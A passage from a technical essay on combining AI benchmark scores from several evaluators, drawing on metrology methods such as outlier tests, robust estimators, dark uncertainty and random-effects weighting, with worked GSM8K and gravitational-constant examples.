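The institutes could use their saved answers to settle whether their scores agree. Singapore's corrected score and the UK's differ by about 19 questions. If the two institutes' results differed on only those 19, all in Singapore's favour, the gap is 19/√19, or 4.4 standard uncertainties. If the two set-ups never failed the same question, their results differed on about 119 questions, and the gap is 19/√119, or 1.7. The usual formula for independent samples also gives 1.7, which is close to the smallest gap possible. Evaluators who share a question set should therefore publish or exchange their results question by question.

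Epoch AI's checks on developers show how much this can matter. Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers had reported for eight models with its own runs, and found no significant difference for any of them:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
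| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

(Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.)

The scores agree too closely for their errors to be independent. If each developer's score had its own error as large as Epoch's, the squares in the last column would add up to about 16. They add up to 3, and a total that low would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The most likely reason is that everyone used the same 198 questions, and the choice of questions probably accounts for most of Epoch's standard error.

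The scores are close, with a typical difference of 1.7 points. But Epoch's test was very unlikely to catch a developer that had inflated its score by two or three points, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that systematic over-estimation is rare. Epoch also notes that the test would not detect a bias in Epoch's own method.

### Removing a result only for an identified cause

ISO's standard for organised checks on laboratories' performance, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), defines an *outlier* as a member of a set that is inconsistent with the other members. An outlier can arise by chance, come from a different population or result from a blunder.

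The strictest policy is to remove or correct a result only when somebody has found a technical error. CCQM warns that "anomalous" does not mean "wrong", and that failing a statistical test is not enough to justify removal. ISO (2005), a draft of the proficiency-testing standard, recommends removing obvious blunders, such as results in the wrong units, before further analysis. If it is unclear whether a result is a blunder, it stays in.

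This policy does not assume that the majority is right. In one of the gravitational measurements that Merkatas and colleagues discuss, the team had accidentally applied a density correction twice. Fixing the mistake moved the team's value slightly further from the consensus, a change that no rule based on closeness to other results would have made.

The drawback is that many errors are never found, because they leave no evidence or nobody has the time to look for them. A bad result then stays in the calculation at full weight. If its stated uncertainty is too small, it may dominate the weighted mean.

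### Grubbs' test and Cochran's test

Statistical tests are a quicker way to identify outliers. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2019), since withdrawn, set out the basic method for measuring how well laboratories reproduce one another's results. It included two such tests.

*Grubbs' test* takes the result furthest from the plain mean and divides its distance by the standard deviation $s$ of all the results:

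$$G = \frac{\max_i |x_i - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}|}{s}$$

*Cochran's test*, which is different from Cochran's Q, checks whether one laboratory's repeated measurements are unusually scattered. It divides the largest laboratory variance by the sum of all the laboratories' variances.

Grubbs' test would not have flagged Singapore's first score as an outlier. The three scores have a plain mean of 93.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4, so $G$ is 1.12. The 5 per cent critical value for three results is about 1.15, which is almost the largest value $G$ can reach. The outlier inflates the standard deviation used to calculate $G$.

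The test also does not use the stated uncertainties. In a key comparison of bromide in salt solution, a similar test, Dixon's, found no outliers among the results from 11 laboratories, yet about half of the 55 pairs disagreed at the 95 per cent level.

Cochran's test is more promising for AI agents because evaluators can rerun a benchmark many times. Suppose three evaluators each run an agent ten times, and the standard deviations of their scores are 5.4, 2.7 and 2.7 points. The test statistic is 0.67, above the 5 per cent critical value of 0.62. The first evaluator may have an unreliable tool server, even if its average score looks normal.

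Automatically excluding results that fail either test removes good results along with bad ones. The remaining results look more consistent than they should, and the calculated uncertainty of their mean is too small. CCQM therefore accepts automatic rejection only at a confidence level of 99 per cent or more and for up to 20 per cent of the results. Under that limit, an organiser would need results from at least five evaluators before dropping one.

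### The largest consistent subset

Cox (2007), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*, proposed a rule that uses the stated uncertainties. If the full set fails the chi-squared test, the pilot laboratory looks for the largest group of results that are consistent with their own weighted mean. If several groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the smallest chi-squared value.

The rule is objective and keeps as many results as possible, and the pilot can write it into the protocol before anyone measures. But the smaller the uncertainty a laboratory states, the easier it is to exclude, so a laboratory can stay in the group by claiming a large one. Toman and Possolo (2008), in *Model Based Uncertainty Analysis in Inter-Laboratory Studies*, object to eliminating laboratories this way because the spread between laboratories is often substantially larger than their stated uncertainties.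 They propose keeping all the results and including that spread in the total uncertainty.

On the first GSM8K scores, the rule produces nothing useful because no group of more than one institute is consistent. Singapore is inconsistent with both of the others, as expected. The British and American scores are also inconsistent with each other, since their 1.6-point gap gives a Q of 4.0, above the critical value of 3.84 for two results.

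After Singapore's correction, the three scores pass the agreement test together, although the British and American scores haven't changed and still fail it as a pair. Such abrupt changes are a reason not to let a 5 per cent threshold decide whose result counts.

### The median and Algorithm A

*Robust estimators* limit the influence of extreme results without excluding anyone. The simplest is the median. If Singapore had scored 50 instead of 89.9, the median of the first three scores would still have been 94.8.

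The median tolerates bad values in up to half of the data, but if the errors are normal and the data set is large, its uncertainty is about 25 per cent larger than that of the mean. It also does not use the stated uncertainties. Bich and colleagues recommend it mainly as a fallback for when a discrepant laboratory neither corrects its result nor withdraws.

ISO's *Algorithm A* is a compromise between the median and the mean. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Robust statistics* (2001) explains the algorithm's method with seven measurements: 4.2, 4.5, 4.9, 5.2, 5.6, 6.2 and 9.9.

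1. Take the median, 5.2, as the first estimate of the centre. For the spread, take the median distance from that centre, 0.7, and multiply it by about 1.5 to get 1.05.
2. Move any value more than 1.5 spreads from the centre to that limit. Here 9.9 becomes 6.775.
3. Calculate the mean of the adjusted values, 5.34, and multiply their standard deviation by 1.134 to get a new spread, 1.04.
4. Return to the original values and repeat with the new estimates until they stop changing.

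The final centre is 5.36, compared with an ordinary mean of 5.8. According to the R Project, whose statistical software includes it, the algorithm is 96 per cent as efficient as the mean on large sets of normal data and still works when about 30 per cent of the values are bad.

Algorithm A fails on the GSM8K scores because one bad score out of three, or 33 per cent, is too large a share for it to handle. In the first round it raises Singapore's 89.9 to 91.2. But the new spread is so wide that 89.9 falls inside the limits in the second round, and the algorithm ends up returning 93.7, the plain mean. CCQM advises against robust methods for fewer than seven results unless there is evidence that they work on such data.

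ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) recommends robust methods partly because the statistician does not have to decide which outliers to exclude. These methods still assume that most results form one roughly symmetrical group. That assumption fails if half the evaluators let a model reason step by step and half do not. The organiser should then report two groups, because a value between them might describe neither procedure.

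| Treatment of 89.9, 94.8 and 96.4 | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean of all three | 94.7 |
| Grubbs' test, then plain mean | 93.7, with nobody excluded |
| Largest consistent subset | No group larger than one |
| Median | 94.8 |
| Algorithm A | 93.7 |
| Correct the identified fault, then weighted mean | 95.9 |

The purely statistical methods that produce a value all put it at least a point below the value after debugging. In this case, reading the transcripts mattered much more than choosing the right estimator.

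### When the outlier is the only correct result

Outlier tests, consistent subsets and robust estimators all favour the majority, even when it is wrong. In a key comparison of the purity of aldrin, a pesticide, most of the 19 results were too high because the laboratories had missed a hard-to-detect impurity. The organisers based the reference value on the four lowest results.

The RedSage-Bench fault described earlier provides an AI version of this problem. Suppose four evaluators use the benchmark's exact-match rule and score Primus-Merged at 0.3 per cent, while a fifth reads the outputs, fixes the rule and gets 80.0 per cent. Only the fifth evaluator has scored the model properly, but Grubbs' test rejects that score even at the 99 per cent level, the largest consistent subset contains only the other four scores, and the median is 0.3 per cent.

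This is a real risk when evaluators share code. An organiser who counts votes should at least count independent implementations instead of organisations.

### When to correct, drop or keep an AI score

A *correction* is justified when the evaluator can point to the fault in the transcripts and would have called it a fault if it had moved the score the other way. Correcting Singapore's parser meets that standard if the parser marked correct answers as wrong. The token limit is less clear. If the protocol fixed a limit and Singapore used a different one, that was an error. If the protocol left the limit open, Singapore's lower score was a valid measurement under a tighter limit, and changing the limit changed the measurand.

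All evaluators should then apply the same correction. If one evaluator's parser misses answers in bold type, the others need to check how their parsers handle bold answers, even if their scores looked fine. Rescoring the saved outputs takes little effort.

Dropping a score makes sense when the run cannot be corrected, for example because a server failed during an unknown share of the attempts and the model is no longer available. The organiser also has to leave a score for a different measurand out of the average, but can report it separately. Exclusion should not let a participant avoid a bad mark. Under both CCQM's guidance and ISO's draft, a participant whose result is left out of the reference value is still assessed against it.

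If a proper search finds nothing wrong with an outlying score, the organiser should keep it. The disagreement is then one of the comparison's results, and the organiser has to increase the uncertainty of any combined value to cover it.

### Why checking only surprising scores creates bias

Debugging only the scores that stand out tends to make results agree and can bias their average, even when everyone investigates honestly. A score often stands out because it differs from the developer's published figure.

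Suppose a model's correct score under the agreed procedure is 80, but its developer has published 84 using a more favourable prompt. Each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of a bug that lowers the score by 4 points and a 20 per cent chance of one that raises it by 4. Evaluators investigate only if their score differs from the published figure by more than 5 points, and they always find the bug when they investigate.

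| Bug | First score | Gap from published score | Investigated? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score (20%) | 76 | 8 | Yes | 80 |
| None (60%) | 80 | 4 | No | 80 |
| Raises the score (20%) | 84 | 0 | No | 84 |

With no checking, the average score would have been 80, which is correct. Selective checking raises it to 80.8 because it removes only the bugs that moved scores away from the published figure. The standard deviation between evaluators also falls, from 2.5 to 1.6 points, so the evaluators appear to agree better even though their average is less accurate. Q cannot detect this error because it measures only agreement.

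Selective debugging could in principle have contributed to Epoch's close match with developers, though shared questions are enough to explain the match and there is no sign that Epoch did this. Readers can't tell the two explanations apart from final scores alone. They would also need each evaluator's first score and a record of what prompted each check.

Evaluators can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of transcripts before they see anyone else's score, and the sample need not be large. Singapore's corrections raised its score by 6.3 points, so at least 6.3 per cent of its first answers had been marked wrong because of the parser or the token limit. A random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of these answers.

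## Estimating unexplained disagreement

When evaluators' results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, the cause may remain unknown, either because a search of the transcripts finds nothing or because the organiser has to publish before the search is finished. Metrologists call this unexplained variation dark uncertainty. They estimate its size from the spread of the results and include it in the uncertainty of the combined value.

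The analytical chemists Thompson and Ellison coined the term in *Dark uncertainty* (2011). They compared uncertainties that chemists had calculated by the GUM's approach with the standard deviation between laboratories for the same methods. In data from routine analysis and international key comparisons, the stated uncertainties tended to be much smaller than the actual spread. Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) reports that in six of 28 key comparisons, the spread predicted from the stated uncertainties was less than a fifth of the observed spread.

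A 2012 technical brief by the same two chemists, also called *Dark uncertainty*, gives the example of laboratories in a European programme that measured lead in tuna. If their stated uncertainties had been right, the standard deviation between laboratories would have been 0.031 parts per million, but it was 0.122, even with outliers discounted. Variances add, so the dark part is √(0.122² − 0.031²), or 0.118. The sources of error that the laboratories knew about explain about 6 per cent of the variance.

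A spread in scores counts as dark uncertainty only if its cause is unknown. The three SQuAD2.0 scores differed widely, but the institutes had deliberately chosen different prompts. The first GSM8K scores are a better example because nobody could explain their spread until the joint debugging.

### How often stated uncertainties are too small

Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and, for every pair of measurements of the same quantity, divided the difference between the two values by their combined stated uncertainty, $\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_j^2}$. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are normally distributed, this ratio should exceed 2 in about one pair in twenty and should almost never exceed 5.

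| Measurements | Pairs with a ratio above 2 | Pairs with a ratio above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Key comparisons | 23% | 6.2% |
| All comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Increasing every laboratory's stated uncertainty would not fix this. If all the laboratories in the key comparisons had doubled theirs, 1.6 per cent of pairs would still have had a ratio above 5. The errors fit a Student-t distribution with two or three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but produces far more extreme values.

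National metrology institutes look worse than medical researchers, probably in part because participants in laboratory comparisons don't know what answer to expect. In physics, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods bring results closer together. Some measurements are also harder than others. Among the six national institutes with the most measurements, Bailey found that errors in physical quantities such as mass and length were close to normally distributed, but errors in chemical analysis had tails as heavy as everyone else's. AI evaluation is probably more like chemical analysis, since a score depends on many interacting details that nobody has modelled.

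Physicists have also underestimated their errors in measuring the fundamental constants. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff introduced a *surprise index*, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old result. If the stated uncertainties were accurate, the index would be 2 per cent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999), put it at about 10 to 40 per cent. In the best-known case, the measured speed of light dipped in the 1930s and 1940s, and some physicists proposed that the true speed might be changing, according to the blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*.

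### Why competent people miss part of the uncertainty

The 2012 brief shows how a chemist can miss a large error in a test for pesticide in food. The chemist extracts the pesticide with a solvent and compares its signal with that of a standard solution. The uncertainties in the weighing, the volumes, the standard and the signal combine to between 1.5 and 2 per cent, and repeat tests might scatter by 5 to 15 per cent. But if the solvent always leaves a third of the pesticide behind, neither figure includes that error. Similarly, an answer parser that always misses the same kind of correct answer lowers a benchmark score by an amount that repeat runs don't reveal.

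Some causes are much harder to foresee. During the first five years of the LEP particle collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then revealed unexplained changes in the accelerator's magnetic field, which physicists eventually traced to current that leaked from an electric railway and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe.

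Some of the causes are psychological. Chemists often estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed test samples, which are easier to measure than the samples customers send in. They are trained to aim for the smallest possible uncertainty, and customers tend to choose the laboratory that quotes the smallest one. Evaluators face similar temptations. A team might measure its run-to-run variation on short multiple-choice questions and quote that figure for an agent evaluation, or hesitate to publish ±8 points next to a rival's ±1.

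Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, judge their own uncertainty well. An AI evaluator working alone almost never gets such feedback, because nobody knows the correct score. Comparing results with other evaluators is the nearest substitute.

In chemistry, the standard deviation between laboratories tends to be about 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty calculated from a detailed budget. The factor need not be the same in AI, but the 7.6-point budget for a single LiveMCPBench run is more likely too small than too large.

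### Multiplying the uncertainties or adding an effect

There are two common ways to model the missing spread. Let $\mu$ be the value everyone is trying to measure, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be an error whose standard deviation is evaluator $i$'s stated uncertainty $u_i$. The multiplicative model is

$$x_i = \mu + \kappa\,\varepsilon_i$$

One model assumes that all the reported uncertainties are too small by the same factor $\kappa$, usually estimated by the Birge ratio. The combined value does not change, but its uncertainty is multiplied by $\kappa$. Particle physicists use this model routinely.

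The additive model, also called the *random-effects model*, is

$$x_i = \mu + \lambda_i + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \lambda_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

In this model, each stated uncertainty $u_i$ is correct for the sources of error it covers, but each evaluator also has its own effect $\lambda_i$. These effects are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, which is called the dark uncertainty. An evaluator's total variance is then $u_i^2 + \tau^2$. This model is standard in medical research and common in metrology.

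The choice between the additive and multiplicative models depends on what probably went wrong. Suppose each evaluator draws its own sample of passages for the reading test DROP and treats questions about the same passage as independent. Going by Miller's figures, all of them would understate their uncertainty by a factor of about three, which is a multiplicative error. But if an evaluator's parser is faulty, running ten times as many questions shrinks $u_i$ without reducing the parser error, so the multiplicative model would wrongly assign a smaller parser error to an evaluator that ran more questions. The additive model is therefore more believable for most AI comparisons.

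On the 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, the multiplicative model gives 6.67429 with a standard uncertainty of 0.00013, and the additive model gives 6.67399 with 0.00025 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). Merkatas and colleagues criticise both models for penalising measurements close to the consensus as heavily as those far from it. They propose sorting the results into overlapping clusters, each with its own $\tau$. With three evaluators and two clusters, that model would have six unknowns, too many to estimate from three scores.

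### The DerSimonian–Laird estimate

The usual way to estimate $\tau$ comes from medical statistics, where DerSimonian and Laird developed it to combine clinical trials. It compares the observed Q with the Q that the additive model predicts. Write $w_i = 1/u_i^2$ for the weights and $\bar{x}$ for the weighted mean. Then Q splits into two parts:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \mu)^2 - \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

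Each $x_i$ has variance $u_i^2 + \tau^2$, so the first part averages $N + \tau^2 \sum w_i$ for $N$ evaluators. The second part averages $1 + \tau^2 \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = N - 1 + \tau^2\left(\sum_i w_i - \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Setting this equal to the observed Q and solving for $\tau^2$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{Q - (N-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}\right)$$

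If Q is below $N-1$, the formula would give a negative variance, so the organiser sets the estimate to zero. The organiser then recalculates the weighted mean with weights $1/(u_i^2 + \hat\tau^2)$. This mean is the combined value, and its standard uncertainty is one over the square root of the sum of those weights.

*Consensus Building* (Koepke and Possolo, 2019) applies this procedure to a comparison of cholesterol measurements in human blood serum. Seven laboratories reported values from 1.705 to 1.777 mg/g. Putting their data into the formula gives a $\tau$ of 0.010 mg/g, which is larger than the uncertainty stated by six of the seven laboratories. The combined value is 1.7294 mg/g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0047 mg/g.

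### The GSM8K scores with dark uncertainty included

The first scores that the Singapore AI Safety Institute published were 89.9, 94.8 and 96.4, with binomial uncertainties of 0.83, 0.61 and 0.51. The weights are 1.45, 2.68 and 3.80, and Q is 44.5. The formula gives

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{44.5 - 2}{7.93 - 2.99} = 8.6$$

and $\tau$ is 2.9 points, several times larger than any institute's stated uncertainty. Sharing the same questions hardly changes this. Even if the choice of questions accounted for all the stated uncertainty, $\tau$ would rise only to 3.0.

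| | Ignoring dark uncertainty | Multiplicative model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's uncertainty | 0.83 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| UK's uncertainty | 0.61 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| US's uncertainty | 0.51 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Combined score | 94.7 ± 0.36 | 94.7 ± 1.7 | 93.8 ± 1.7 |
| Distance to the debugged mean, in standard uncertainties | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

After debugging, the weighted mean was 95.9. An estimate that ignored dark uncertainty would have been 3.5 standard uncertainties away from this value, whereas the intervals from both models comfortably include it. This check is useful but not independent, because both means include the British and American scores. The debugged mean is also not the true value.

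The multiplicative model comes closer here partly by luck. Above 50 per cent, the binomial formula gives higher scores smaller uncertainties, so the weighted mean gives them more weight, and in this case the low score was the faulty one.

The additive model moved the combined score in the wrong direction, from 94.7 to 93.8. It assumes that evaluators' effects average out to zero, so Koepke and Possolo want participants good enough that their values fall roughly around the true one. That assumption is doubtful for AI because parser faults, truncated answers and failed requests usually cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and seldom the reverse. Of the extreme faults described earlier from the audit by Berriche and colleagues, only the one with Gemma-4 raised a score. When such faults are common, the combined score will probably be too low, and a symmetrical interval around it will not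 show this bias.

### How little three evaluators reveal about tau

The estimate of 2.9 points is very uncertain. For the first GSM8K scores, a 95 per cent interval for $\tau$ runs from 1.6 to 21 points. To find this interval, one recalculates Q with each variance set to $u_i^2 + \tau^2$ and keeps the values of $\tau$ for which Q is neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. A simpler estimate, which subtracts the average stated variance from the plain variance of the three scores, gives 3.3.

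More evaluators help, though not quickly. When $\tau$ is much larger than the stated uncertainties, the 95 per cent interval is roughly as follows:

| Evaluators | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate |

The standard uncertainty of 1.7 points for the combined score is calculated as if $\tau$ were known, so doubling it gives a 95 per cent interval that is too narrow. A cautious organiser could ignore the stated uncertainties and use the plain mean of the three scores with a Student-t interval, which allows for the small number of results. That gives 93.7 ± 8.4. The upper limit is above 100 per cent, which is impossible and shows that a normal model fits scores near the maximum poorly, but the width fairly reflects how little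 three scores can establish.

An organiser can get more information by having the same evaluators run several benchmarks and estimating one $\tau$ for all of them. Three evaluators and ten benchmarks would provide up to 20 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The effective number would be smaller, since a parser that fails on one benchmark may fail on the next. A Bayesian analysis could also use earlier comparisons to set a prior for $\tau$, but AI evaluators have hardly any yet.

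### Three measurements of a 13-nanometre line

*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an industry combines a few results and assumes that they agree. Chip makers need to measure the widths of extremely thin lines on their chips. An industry roadmap sets a target uncertainty of ±0.17 nm at 95 per cent confidence by 2028 and recommends combining several measurement methods because no single method is likely to reach it.

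The researchers, from the US standards institute NIST, reanalysed an earlier comparison of three methods on lines about 13 nm wide:

| Method | Width (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
| X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

The three methods gave inconsistent results. A random-effects model gives a width of 13.0 ± 0.8 nm and a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm, with a 95 per cent interval for the dark uncertainty from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. If all three methods had measured the same width without bias, their weighted mean would be 13.1 nm with an uncertainty of about ±0.15 nm, and the industry would appear to have met its target. Ignoring the dark uncertainty therefore understates the total uncertainty by as much as a factor of five.

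The DerSimonian–Laird formula gives a $\tau$ of about 0.4 nm on these data, and doubling the standard uncertainty of the combined width gives an interval of only ±0.5 nm. This is another reason to distrust the formula's narrow intervals when there are three results.

Dixson and colleagues also warn against enlarging the uncertainties just until the results pass a consistency test. The linewidth results pass after a quarter of the necessary variance is added. For the first GSM8K scores, the same shortcut would give a $\tau$ of 1.8 points instead of 2.9.

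The transmission and X-ray widths look marginally consistent with each other, so anyone who had only those two results would have missed the disagreement that the scanning microscope reveals. $\tau$ captures only the errors that differ between methods, so it is a lower limit on the errors missing from the budgets.

### Whether tau excuses faults that someone should find

An evaluator might object that including $\tau$ discourages people from looking for the causes of disagreement. Singapore's set-up had specific faults, yet the additive model raises the uncertainty of all three scores and can make the faulty score look ordinary. Singapore's residual was −6.4 with the stated uncertainties, but it is only −1.5 with $\tau$ included, which is within the usual limit of ±2. An organiser who looked only at the residual with $\tau$ included would have had no reason to ask Singapore to check its software.

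The objection is right about the residuals. An organiser should include $\tau$ in the uncertainty of the combined score, but use the stated uncertainties alone to decide whom to question. In their conventional calculation of degrees of equivalence, Koepke and Possolo similarly simulate each laboratory's error from its stated uncertainty without adding $\tau$.

The objection doesn't justify leaving $\tau$ out, though. Omitting it doesn't help find the fault, and it means publishing 94.7 ± 0.36, a range plainly too narrow for the three scores. Including $\tau$ quantifies the unexplained disagreement, and the estimate falls as causes are found and corrected. After the institutes corrected the parsing and token limits, the same formula gives a $\tau$ of 0.6 points and a combined score of 95.8 ± 0.5. The remaining 0.6 might come from the UK's different worked examples, or it might not reflect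 a real difference at all, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 5.5.

Explaining a disagreement between measurements can take years. In 1999, a Chinese group published a value of 6.6699 ± 0.0007 for the gravitational constant. In 2005, it corrected the value to 6.6723, a shift of more than three of the original standard uncertainties, because it had not allowed for the air that its heavy masses displaced or for their uneven density. During those six years, a combined value could properly account for the missing corrections only by including a dark uncertainty term.

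Dixson and colleagues recommend a procedure that answers most of the objection. The participants first test for dark uncertainty. If they find some, each one reviews its own measurements and uncertainty budget, corrects any mistakes and adds anything it left out. They use a random-effects model only if the disagreement remains after that review. For an AI comparison, the organiser should also report $\tau$ separately and list the checks the evaluators have already made, so that nobody mistakes $\tau$ for ordinary sampling error.

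## Computing a consensus value from evaluators of uneven quality

To combine several scores into one consensus value, the organiser has to decide how much weight to give each. The usual rule gives more weight to evaluators who state smaller uncertainties. This works if every evaluator accounts for their sources of error honestly and thoroughly, but an evaluator who leaves one out also states a smaller uncertainty and so gets more weight.

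The LiveMCPBench uncertainty budget shows how much a weighted mean can favor an evaluator that overlooks sources of error. If two evaluators make the same measurement, one that includes every source of error states a standard uncertainty of 7.6 points for a single run, while one that considers only the variation between runs states 5.4. An inverse-variance weighted mean then gives the second evaluator's score about twice as much weight.

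Equal weights would remove this reward, but they would treat a team that ran 50 items like one that ran 2,000. Koepke and Possolo hold that no value should dominate the consensus simply because it has a small uncertainty, and they recommend the random-effects weights $1/(u_i^2+\tau^2)$. When the dark uncertainty $\tau$ is large compared with the stated uncertainties, these weights are nearly equal. For the first GSM8K scores, weights based on the stated uncertainties alone are 18 per cent for Singapore, 34 for the UK and 48 for the US. Including a $\tau$ of 2.9 points changes them to 32, 34 and 34. Even an evaluator that claimed zero uncertainty would then get only 8 per cent more weight than Singapore.

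These weights lose little precision, because halving a sampling error of 0.8 points hardly improves a score that also has an unexplained error of 2.9 points. But $\tau$ is the same for every evaluator, so a careless evaluator gets about the same weight as a skilled one that ran as many items.

### Sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant

Physicists have a severe version of this problem with the gravitational constant, *G*, which sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. Most measure it with a torsion balance, in which heavy masses pull on smaller ones hanging from a thin fibre, twisting the fibre slightly. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, relies on 16 results from 1982 to 2018. They range from 6.67191 to 6.67559, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² (used for every value of *G* below).

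Merkatas and colleagues calculate a Birge ratio of 3.6 and a Q of 198 for these results. Q would average 15 if the results were consistent. Rinaldi, Middleton and colleagues (2022) report in *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* that 41 of the 120 possible pairs disagree by more than three standard uncertainties.

Weighting by stated uncertainty gives 47 per cent of the weight to two results that a Chinese group published in 2018. The two differ by 2.7 times their combined standard uncertainty, so at least one is probably less accurate than its stated uncertainty suggests. The most heavily weighted of the 16 results counts 161 times as much as the least, a ratio that falls to four with a $\tau$ of 0.00056.

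Merkatas and colleagues tried 14 methods of combining the results. These are six of them:

| Method | *G* | Standard uncertainty | Dark uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, with uncertainties multiplied by the Birge ratio | 6.67429 | 0.00014 | none |
| Random-effects mean (DerSimonian–Laird) | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Random-effects mean (restricted maximum likelihood) | 6.67389 | 0.00026 | 0.00095 |
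| Laplace model with weighted median | 6.67408 | 0.00030 | 0.00127 |
| Bayesian mixture | 6.67408 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 and 0.0011 |
| Linear opinion pool | 6.67377 | 0.00117 | none |

The first value is the highest because its weights still depend only on the stated uncertainties, and the results with the smallest uncertainties mostly lie near 6.6743. The two random-effects rows use the same model and differ only in how they estimate $\tau$.

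Across all 14 methods, the variation between the estimates is about 78 per cent of the median standard uncertainty. Merkatas and colleagues think professional statisticians could reasonably choose any of these methods. An organiser should therefore name the method in the protocol, before anyone can see which gives the most convenient answer.

### What the estimators assume

The random-effects model assumes that evaluator effects follow a normal distribution, which makes very large effects rare. The *Laplace model* uses a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails, which allows for an occasional result that is far off. Its best-fitting centre is a weighted median. To find it, the organiser sorts the scores, adds up their weights starting from the lowest score, and takes the score at which the sum reaches half the total weight.

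For *G*, the answer of 6.67408 matches the plain median because $\tau$ is so large that the weights are nearly equal. For the first GSM8K scores, the weighted median is 94.8, the British score, whether the weights are equal or come from the stated uncertainties. With three evaluators, then, this method amounts to taking the middle score.

A *linear opinion pool* treats each result as one expert's opinion about the right value. A computer picks a laboratory at random, draws a value from the distribution that its result and uncertainty describe, and repeats this many thousands of times. The consensus value is the average of the draws. If the laboratories have equal weights, the variance of the draws is

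$$u_{\text{pool}}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Under this formula, adding laboratories does not by itself reduce the uncertainty, because the pool keeps the full spread of their opinions. The random-effects model's uncertainty falls with $N$ because the model assumes that the laboratories' errors partly cancel. In the cholesterol comparison, the pool's standard uncertainty was 0.0222 mg/g, nearly five times that of the random-effects mean. For the first GSM8K scores, the pool gives 93.7 ± 2.8 and the random-effects model gives 93.8 ± 1.7.

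Rinaldi and colleagues reach a similarly wide result for *G*, 6.6740 ± 0.0015, by using the distribution of the experiments' values as the distribution for *G* itself. They argue that when systematic errors are present, there is no reason to expect the most precise experiment to be the most accurate. Henry Cavendish was just as cautious when he measured the density of the Earth in 1798. Merkatas and colleagues point out that he based his uncertainty on the spread of 23 determinations rather than on the uncertainty of their average, which would have been 4.8 times smaller.

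The pool overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, but it suits an organiser who doubts that the errors cancel. The organiser can also weight the opinions unequally to reflect known differences in skill.

Merkatas and colleagues propose a clustering model, the *Bayesian mixture*. For *G*, its two groups have dark uncertainties of 0.0004 and 0.0011. The probability that a result belongs to each group depends on how far it lies from the consensus relative to its stated uncertainty. One of the 2018 Chinese results is 0.0004 above the consensus, but that is about five times its stated uncertainty. The model therefore treats it more like a 1982 result that lies 0.0016 away than like the other Chinese result.

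This is attractive because it penalises overconfidence directly, but the evidence for a second group is weak. The two-group model scored −173.9 and the one-group model −170.8, with uncertainties of 8 and 5, on a measure of how well each predicts a result left out of the fit (lower is better). The two-group model also uses 19 parameters to describe 16 measurements.

### Corrections to individual experiments

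Seven of the 16 values differ from those first published. A group at the University of Washington realised that it had overlooked a small mass at the top of its fibre, and sent CODATA a corrected value without publishing an erratum. CODATA adjusted three older results because the fibres were not perfectly elastic.

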